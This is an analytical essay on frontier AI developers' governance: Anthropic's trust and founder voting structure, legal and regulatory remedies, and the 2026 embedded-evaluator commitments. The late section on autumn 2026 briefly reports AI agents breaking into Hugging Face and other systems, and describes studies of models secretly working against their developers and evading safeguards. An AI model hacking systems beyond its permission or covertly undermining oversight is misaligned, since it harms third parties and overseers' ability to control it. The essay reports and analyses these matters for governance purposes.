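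Records of what guardians do would help most. After a year or two, OpenAI's safety committee could publish a list of the delays it asked for, the reason for each, and what later testing or use of the model revealed. If most of the delays caught real problems that managers had been ready to accept, it would be hard to argue that guardians add nothing. If the committee mostly delayed harmless models, Weiss's worry about competence would look right. Outside researchers could compare the results with decisions at developers that have no guardians, if they accounted for how capable each model was.

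The choices of founders who know the options and have no old structure to replace are also some evidence. Gioino says neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted guardians when they left OpenAI and started their own companies. If so, two people who had seen guardians up close decided against them. But Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has not published its structure, and founders have a personal reason to avoid anyone who could dismiss them. Their choice would be stronger evidence if they had given up control to someone else and still rejected guardians.

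Lock-in could also be tested if adoption became easier, for example if a state offered a ready-made guardian structure and investors said they would accept it. If lock-in is why developers have neglected these structures, many should then adopt it. If they still didn't, they would probably have some other objection. It might be that guardians don't work, or that they constrain the company more than it wants. Only the record of guardians' decisions could distinguish these two possibilities.

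Fried told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. A long period without a crisis would reassure investors, but it would be weak evidence of safety, because guardians who never challenged the company would have the same record.

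## How Anthropic came to adopt and revise its trust

Anthropic is the only frontier developer that chose to give power over its board to people its investors didn't select. OpenAI's nonprofit existed before its business did, whereas Anthropic began as a company with investors and added its trust two years later. Anthropic's history is therefore the best evidence of what it takes for a developer to choose such a design. The company changed much of its structure before listing its shares in November 2026.

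### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders first set up the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC), which left investors free to choose the directors. The company later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the trust, explain that Anthropic gave it a new class of shares, Class T, which had almost no financial value but carried the right to elect directors.

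That right grew in stages, from electing one of five directors to two and eventually three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising a certain amount of money, so early investors had some years before the trust could elect a majority.

The trust has five voting trustees. Anthropic chose the first ones, and trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, which makes it easy for the others to drop a colleague who is reckless, but also one who is stubborn.

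The trustees may ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer data, for example, or when a request would clearly be too expensive to meet. It must warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps.

Two features make the trust less of a safety body than its reputation suggests. Its purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must combine the pursuit of profit with the mission, and a trustee who cared only about safety would depart from that purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement also limits enforcement to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, the people best placed to sue would be those with money in the company, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general.

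The 2023 documents allowed three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent.

The last of these is the failsafe, which requires a supermajority that grows over time. Morley and colleagues justify the increase by the technology's growing power. If the threshold rose from 75% to 85%, to use invented figures, holders of just over 15% of the votes could protect the trust, where they previously needed just over 25%. A higher threshold therefore makes the trust more secure, particularly if the founders support it and hold a large share of the votes.

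### What stayed private

Outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic published its charter but not the related agreements. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the failsafe's full details were still not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter that applied just before the listing. The charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. So loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was private. A separate voting agreement, also private, might limit whom the trust can appoint.

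Earlier versions of the charter had contained another check on the trust. Some board decisions, listed in a private agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by preferred investors. The trust's directors could therefore never have approved one of these decisions on their own, even with a majority of the board, because three directors out of five is 60% and four out of seven is 57%. The threshold seems to have been chosen to be just above three out of five, though this is a guess.

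The rule's effect on safety depends on what was on the list. If the list covered an action, such as replacing a senior executive, the rule made it harder for the trust's directors to take that action. It didn't make them approve anything, so they could still have refused to release a model if the release needed a board vote. The rule was gone from the charter by October 2026, although loops thinks another private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

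The trust also needed to fill its seats to keep its majority. By then it was entitled to elect four of seven directors, but one of them, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and the trust hadn't replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the trust had lost its working majority without anyone using the failsafe. Under the charter, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would have decided.

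### The structure after the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it filed a public version on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

- **Class A** is for the public and carries one vote per share.
- **Class N** has the same economic rights but generally no votes. Its holders are mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and the shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.
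- **Class T** is the trust's single share, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. It has no economic rights and no vote on general matters.
- **Class F** is a single share held by Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders. It always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and has no economic rights.
- **Class E** is for employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters. According to thezvi, these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity.

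UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying CNBC, reports that Anthropic knows of no direct precedent for its structure among public companies. The structure's individual parts are more familiar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares them with arrangements at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and at the New York Times, where a family trust's shares elect most of the directors.

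The founders hold 50.1% of the vote but own roughly 9% to 13% of the company. Their holdings, as listed by Financial Express, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, or $1.5 trillion if all options and similar rights are counted. Those values imply totals of roughly 13 billion and 18 billion shares. Issuing more shares will reduce the founders' ownership percentage but not their share of the vote.

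Class A and Class F shareholders together elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so in practice the founders pick them. The Straits Times reported in September that these would be Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a third person whom Anthropic had not yet named. Before the listing, preferred investors had chosen the seventh director, so outside investors lost the only seat they controlled. Thezvi calls one of the trust's four seats "trickier" than the others, and losing any of them would end the trust's one-seat majority.

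The table compares the arrangements.

| | Design of 2023 | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven, one of them vacant | Four of seven |
| Other seats | Other shareholders | Common shareholders two, preferred investors one | In practice, founders three |
| General shareholder votes | Shareholders, under the charter's class rules | Shareholders, under the charter's class rules | Founders hold 50.1% |
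| Power to override the trust | Supermajority of shareholders | Probably the same, through a private agreement | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |

When the founders' share expires, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. If the trust had also lost its power by then, a hostile buyer with most of the votes would normally need to win two annual elections to take over a seven-member board. This would slow down shareholders who wanted to remove reckless directors as much as it would a reckless buyer.

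Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some requirements about independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. It is odd that a trust meant to oversee managers allows a manager on this committee, but the committee can't stop the trust from electing its own directors.

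The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about testing dangerous products before release. But neither man is an AI specialist, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for technical judgements.

Anthropic has completed the offering. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao (2026), reported in *SEC Form 4* selling 830,000 shares on 27 November for $90 to $92 each, above the offer price but below the first day's opening price.

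### Who can now overrule the trust

The failsafe appears to have survived, but different people now hold it. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, Class E has a purpose that its description, "certain limited matters", doesn't reveal. A headline on Gioino's article before the listing, which warned that Wall Street could veto the safety mission, would then fit the 2023 design better than the new one.

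In 2023, the failsafe protected shareholders from trustees who might spend too much of their money on the mission. If thezvi is right, it now mainly protects the people who run the company. Suppose the trust's four directors outvote the founders' three and hold back a model that would earn $10 billion. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, when all they could do was threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a lawful way to help overrule the trust while keeping their jobs.

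Anthropic's employees may be harder to win over than this comparison suggests, because their votes come from shares they have promised to give away. When those shares rise, the gain goes to the charities rather than the employees. But many employees also have shares and options they haven't pledged. After his sale, Rao still directly held about 2 million shares, plus options on another 11 million from the same grant, together worth over $1 billion at that week's prices. Few of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees can have nearly that much, but many presumably have enough to care about the share price.

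The override could also help safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. Thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. If such trustees appointed directors who wanted to release a model the founders considered dangerous, the founders would need some way to resist them.

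### Why Anthropic adopted the trust

The founders' convictions are the most obvious explanation. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that laws and social norms did not yet constrain the companies developing it. They also believed that safety and commercial success went together. That belief makes the trust look less like a sacrifice, because founders who expect safety to help the business will expect guardians to do it little harm.

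There is some evidence of conviction beyond the company's own statements. Anthropic created the trust voluntarily, and its founders gave up the ability to choose most of the board. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so each would keep about $4 billion. That would still give them a large reason to care about the share price, though a much smaller one. According to the prospectus, Anthropic also chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, though that might simply have been a sensible business decision.

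The founders' experience at OpenAI probably mattered too. They left in 2020 after working under a nonprofit that controlled a business, so they knew that investors need not control the company they fund. Anthropic published its account of the trust two months before the crisis over Altman's dismissal, so that crisis can't explain the trust or its original failsafe. Ben & Jerry's dispute with Unilever, however, had been public since 2021, and Fried and Reiter suggest that the risk of such a dispute can explain the failsafe. Their inference is plausible, but Anthropic did not give this reason itself.

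Timing made the trust much easier to adopt. Anthropic created it during a $450 million funding round, which supplied about 0.3% of the $141.1 billion the company had raised by the end of June 2026. The investors who provided most of the rest bought into a company that already had a trust. If Anthropic had waited, it would have had to ask Amazon, Google and many others to accept less influence than they had paid for. But the founders didn't need to create it at the beginning, when they had little idea how large the company would become.

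The company also had willing lawyers. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) says Wilson Sonsini had reportedly advised Anthropic since 2022, and the firm also appears as counsel on the 2026 prospectus. Lawyers who had designed the trust were unlikely to advise against it because it was unfamiliar. Their willingness was more a result of the founders' wishes than a separate cause, since the founders could have hired another firm if this one had refused. Founders with less money or interest might have given up after one firm refused.

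Anthropic's bargaining power explains why investors agreed to the trust, but not why the founders asked for it. By 2026 its bargaining position was very strong. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the shares, but Anthropic still priced them above its initial range. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

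Large investors can still put pressure on the trust's directors through contracts, and a share structure can't prevent this. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the trust's directors delayed an important model, Anthropic might miss a target and lose some of that money, even though Google's Class N shares carry no vote.

Conviction therefore seems to have been the deciding factor, while timing and bargaining power allowed Anthropic to act on it. This is a judgement about one company, and most of the evidence about its motives comes from the company or its lawyers.

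### Safety control or founder control

Anthropic justifies the extra votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that the new structure could obstruct an unwanted takeover or an attempt by shareholders to remove directors. Without special votes, the founders would have had fairly little voting power after the listing because the seven of them had split their holding almost equally, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

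The structure spreads power more widely than those of companies with one dominant founder, because Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders. Founders also lose their place if they leave the company or sell too many shares. But Amodei has some more influence because he votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo.

Critics reply that the public has to trust a very small group. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that even Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no place in Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could shield long-term research from investors but objects that a few people's judgements on safety and access may shape Anthropic's products for years.

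The critics seem to be right that the revision mainly strengthens the founders. The trust already elected most of the board, and the board must normally propose a charter change or a merger before shareholders can vote on it. The trust's directors could therefore have blocked a plan to abandon PBC status or sell the company to a reckless buyer even before the revision. The founders' share adds a second check on these decisions, which is useful if the trust fails, but more immediately it lets the founders fill the other three seats.

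The revision's value for safety depends on who is on each side of a dispute. If public investors want a faster release and the founders and trust want more testing, the new structure is much safer than an ordinary corporation, because investors have no vote that could settle the matter. If the founders want the faster release and the trust objects, the new structure may be weaker than the 2023 design, because the founders would need only the support of employees, who work for them, rather than a supermajority of all shareholders. How much weaker depends on how many employees must agree.

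No serious disagreement between the founders and the trust has yet become public. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. The trustees did not openly object, and they may have agreed with the decision. Thezvi expects the founders' power to expire well after the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trust would be able to act more freely only after the founders had made the most important decisions.

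### Which developers could do the same

Other leading developers could easily pay for similar legal work, and several have had equally eager investors. OpenAI has little need to copy Anthropic's trust, though, because its nonprofit already appoints the whole board.

Meta has a different advantage, because Mark Zuckerberg's supervoting shares mean he could create a trust with much less help from outside investors than most chief executives would need. He would have to give up some of his own control, as Anthropic's founders did, and he has shown no public sign of wanting to. Musk had a similar opportunity at xAI, but the company gave up even its status as a benefit corporation. Google DeepMind's managers wanted independence but lacked the power to secure it because they no longer owned the company.

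Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab come closest to Anthropic's position in 2023. Former OpenAI leaders started both companies and could choose a structure before most of their future investors arrived. If Gioino is right that neither adopted guardians, good timing and experience of OpenAI are not enough to lead a company to adopt them.

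## What makes developers change their governance

Few founders share the convictions that led Anthropic's founders to give up control, so most developers will need some other reason to adopt a stronger structure. A remedy works only if it removes whatever is stopping them. A court ruling might reassure a nervous lawyer, but it won't persuade a founder who dislikes being overruled. Some remedies also lead a developer to document more without changing who decides what it releases.

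### Clearer law

Lawyers can spread a new clause quickly once they think it is safe. Companies used to face lawsuits over the same merger in several states at once, so some began to require shareholders to bring disputes about company law in a single court, usually in the state of incorporation. *The Private Ordering Solution to Multiforum Shareholder Litigation* (Romano and Sanga, 2017) examined the 746 American public companies that had adopted this exclusive-forum clause. No company going public in 2007 had the clause, but nearly every Delaware company going public by 2014 did. Romano and Sanga found that law firms drove the change.

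Doubts about the clause's validity faded over the same period. In 2010 a Delaware judge suggested that charters could contain it, and in 2013 the Court of Chancery upheld versions that the boards of Chevron and FedEx had adopted as bylaws. The legislature confirmed the clause by statute in 2015. Lawyers evidently didn't wait for complete certainty, since almost every new company had the clause before the statute.

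For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the forum rulings would be a ruling that upheld an outside expert's veto over releases. It would probably help, but less than the forum rulings did, because managers would have a reason to resist a veto that took power away from them. They had no reason to resist the exclusive-forum clause when their lawyers suggested it, since it spared them duplicate lawsuits and left their power intact.

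Delaware's legislature tried a more direct remedy with the PBC, by lowering the shareholder vote that an existing company needs to become one.

| In force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class of shares | Two-thirds of each class |
| August 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting shares | Two-thirds of the voting shares |
| July 2020 | Majority of the voting shares | Majority of the voting shares |

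Under the first rule, holders of just over a tenth of any class of shares could block a conversion. The 2020 amendments also narrowed directors' liability and ended objecting shareholders' special right to demand payment for their shares. In February 2021 the software company Veeva Systems became the first listed company to convert, and the drug company United Therapeutics followed later that year. Few other large listed companies have converted. Veeva's shareholders approved the change almost unanimously, so it would probably have passed under the two-thirds rule too. The lower threshold seems less important than the other changes or Veeva's own wish to convert.

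The amendments also made it easier to leave, so a reform meant to encourage PBCs also weakened the form as a promise.

### Imitation

Companies copy some practices much faster than others. In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), the sociologists Davis and Greve compared two responses to the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a hostile buyer's stake passes a set size, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. A golden parachute is a large payment to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread rapidly between companies that shared a director, while parachutes spread slowly, mostly among companies in the same area.

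Davis and Greve link this difference to how legitimate each practice looked. A director could recommend the pill to another board as a way to protect shareholders, especially after the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in 1985. Parachutes looked self-serving, so executives seem to have wanted to see their local peers accept them first.

Parachutes also changed as they spread. *How Golden Parachutes Unfolded* (Fiss, Kennedy and Davis, 2012) examines how companies modify a contested practice when they adopt it. The law can influence these changes in ways legislators didn't intend. In 1984 Congress put a penalty tax on parachutes worth at least three times an executive's average pay, and many companies then set theirs at 2.99 times. Mission guardians are at least as contested, so later adopters will probably weaken them too. This fits Fried and Reiter's forecast that other companies will copy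 Anthropic's failsafe.

Companies once learned of the poison pill through directors they shared, but practices mostly no longer spread this way. In *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, Chu and Davis (2016) studied more than 27,000 directors on almost 2,500 American boards. In 1974 over 90 people sat on five or more major boards, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500. Chu and Davis found that shared directors no longer explained how practices spread. Rival AI developers have even less opportunity to learn from each other this way, because American competition law generally forbids the same person to sit on the boards of two competitors.

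AI developers do copy each other's documents. In September 2023, Anthropic described its trust and published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. By late 2025, eleven other companies had published broadly similar frameworks, but no other frontier developer had copied the trust. The comparison is a little unfair, because governments pressed for frameworks and got sixteen companies to promise them at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Still, a framework must be much easier to imitate because it leaves managers in charge.

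### What governments require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

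The table compares what each one asks of a large developer.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Roles inside the company | Describe its own arrangements | Describe its own arrangements | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks |
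| Outside evaluators | Explain how it uses them | Explain how it uses them | Use them, with some exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, under the AI Act |

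The EU code comes closest to reorganising a company. It lists a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal auditors as examples of who could take responsibility for managing risk, and most developers' frameworks lacked these in 2025. Under the code, a developer should go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, but the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them.

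The two American laws let a company choose its own governance and then require it to follow what it wrote. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish its reasons when it significantly changes its framework. These rules make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise, but they also give it another reason to promise little.

Both states considered going further. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given the state some control over release decisions, but the final version dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but California's legislators removed the requirement.

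The American penalties are tiny compared with frontier developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so California's maximum penalty for a single violation equals roughly 12 minutes of revenue. The European maximum, calculated on the same nine months' revenue, would be about $1 billion. Only the European penalty looks large enough to affect a decision about a profitable model.

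California's rule on internal reporting may change developers' governance more than the state's fines do. A large developer must give staff who assess catastrophic risks a way to report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors who ignored such a warning would find it harder to show that they had met their duty to monitor critical risks.

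### Making outside audits easier to accept

Two Californian bills from 2025 address different reasons why developers avoid outside audits. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm involving their models. The draft is close to Ball's proposal and addresses the same fear of liability.

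AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and give people a way to report misconduct. A register could help careful developers find credible auditors, and make it harder for careless developers to hire a friendly consultancy and call its audit independent.

The main weakness of SB 813 is that developers would choose their certifier and presumably pay it, so certifiers might compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but would probably learn about the problem only after an accident.

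Neither bill would let an auditor stop a release, but under SB 813 a developer that lost its certificate would lose its legal protection. If that protection were worth billions of dollars, managers would have a strong reason to do what the certifier asked.

### A compulsory safety committee

After studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen argue that unusual governance structures have created conflicts of their own, and that company law should instead require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. No start-up would then put off investors by being the first to have a committee, and every start-up lawyer would soon know how to set one up.

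American law has a successful precedent for requiring companies to change their governance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led stock exchanges to require every listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee receives complaints about the accounts and hires the outside auditor, so managers no longer choose who checks their figures.

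A safety committee would be harder to make effective than an audit committee. Accountants have detailed standards for what a company's accounts should contain, but there is no equally settled standard for when a model is safe enough to release. Weiss's worry about competence also applies, because few people both understand frontier models well and have no stake in a company that makes them.

Control is a bigger problem. Suppose a founder has enough votes to choose all seven directors of an AI developer, and three of them form the safety committee. If the committee can only advise, the other four can outvote it. Even if it can block a release, the founder can replace its members with more agreeable ones, unless the law protects them from removal. Without that protection, the committee would mostly put its warnings in writing, though directors might still hesitate to overrule them.

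The law would also have to cover the right companies. American company law is mostly state law, so a developer could avoid one state's requirement by incorporating in another. A rule that applied only to start-ups would leave out Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. A federal rule for every company that trains models above a certain size would solve both problems, but Congress would have to pass it.

### The promises of autumn 2026

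Security incidents changed developers' behaviour faster than any of these laws. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, giving evaluators what he called "employee level" access.

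On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It fits on a single page and asks each company for four things, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as layers of controls and audits:

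- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the controls

The committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and must make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. As written, this is close to what Fan and Nguyen want. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner and agree with it on what the examination will cover. OpenAI already had a safety committee that could stop a release, and Anthropic's prospectus listed a safety and risk committee in October, so the fourth layer probably required little change at either company.

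Anthropic has carried out much of its own pledge. The company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

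Publication rules matter even more than access, because an evaluator who can't disclose a serious problem has little influence. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined details but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed details.

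Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, in the lowest. At that tier, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the section of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. The consultancy Accenture is at an early stage of similar work.

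OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, it announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. According to ITPro, the assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task.

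This is deep access to particular projects, but less than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

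The restriction on conversations seems the most damaging. Employees who think their managers are ignoring a danger are the people an evaluator most needs to hear from, and they are unlikely to speak freely if the company knows about the meeting. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff for much the same reason.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, it may have an easier standard to meet than the one it had already accepted.

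Mowshowitz also says that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, while ITPro attributes the decision to political pressure. OpenAI was under pressure, but the summer's incidents and Anthropic's example are more likely causes. California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced the pilot, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the agreements must have taken some time to negotiate, so the lawsuit came too late to explain them.

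The episode suggests that rivals match each other's announcements more readily than they match the terms. Altman made his promise within a day, when it required almost nothing of OpenAI, but the company had two months to decide how much access to give. Future promises may still be easier to check, because METR now works inside both companies and is better placed than any previous outsider to tell whether they keep their word. A way to check promises was one of the missing conditions for an agreement between rivals, although confidentiality rules will limit what METR can say about either company.

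Independence is still a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But they depend on it for access, and a company that dislikes a report could decline to invite them back. The government might eventually set firmer rules. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring.

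Neither company has given its evaluators any power to delay a model's release. They can affect a release only by informing people who have that power, such as OpenAI's safety committee or the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. A critical report from METR would make it harder for those people to approve a dangerous release, and if METR published it in time, customers, investors and prosecutors would know what the directors had been told.
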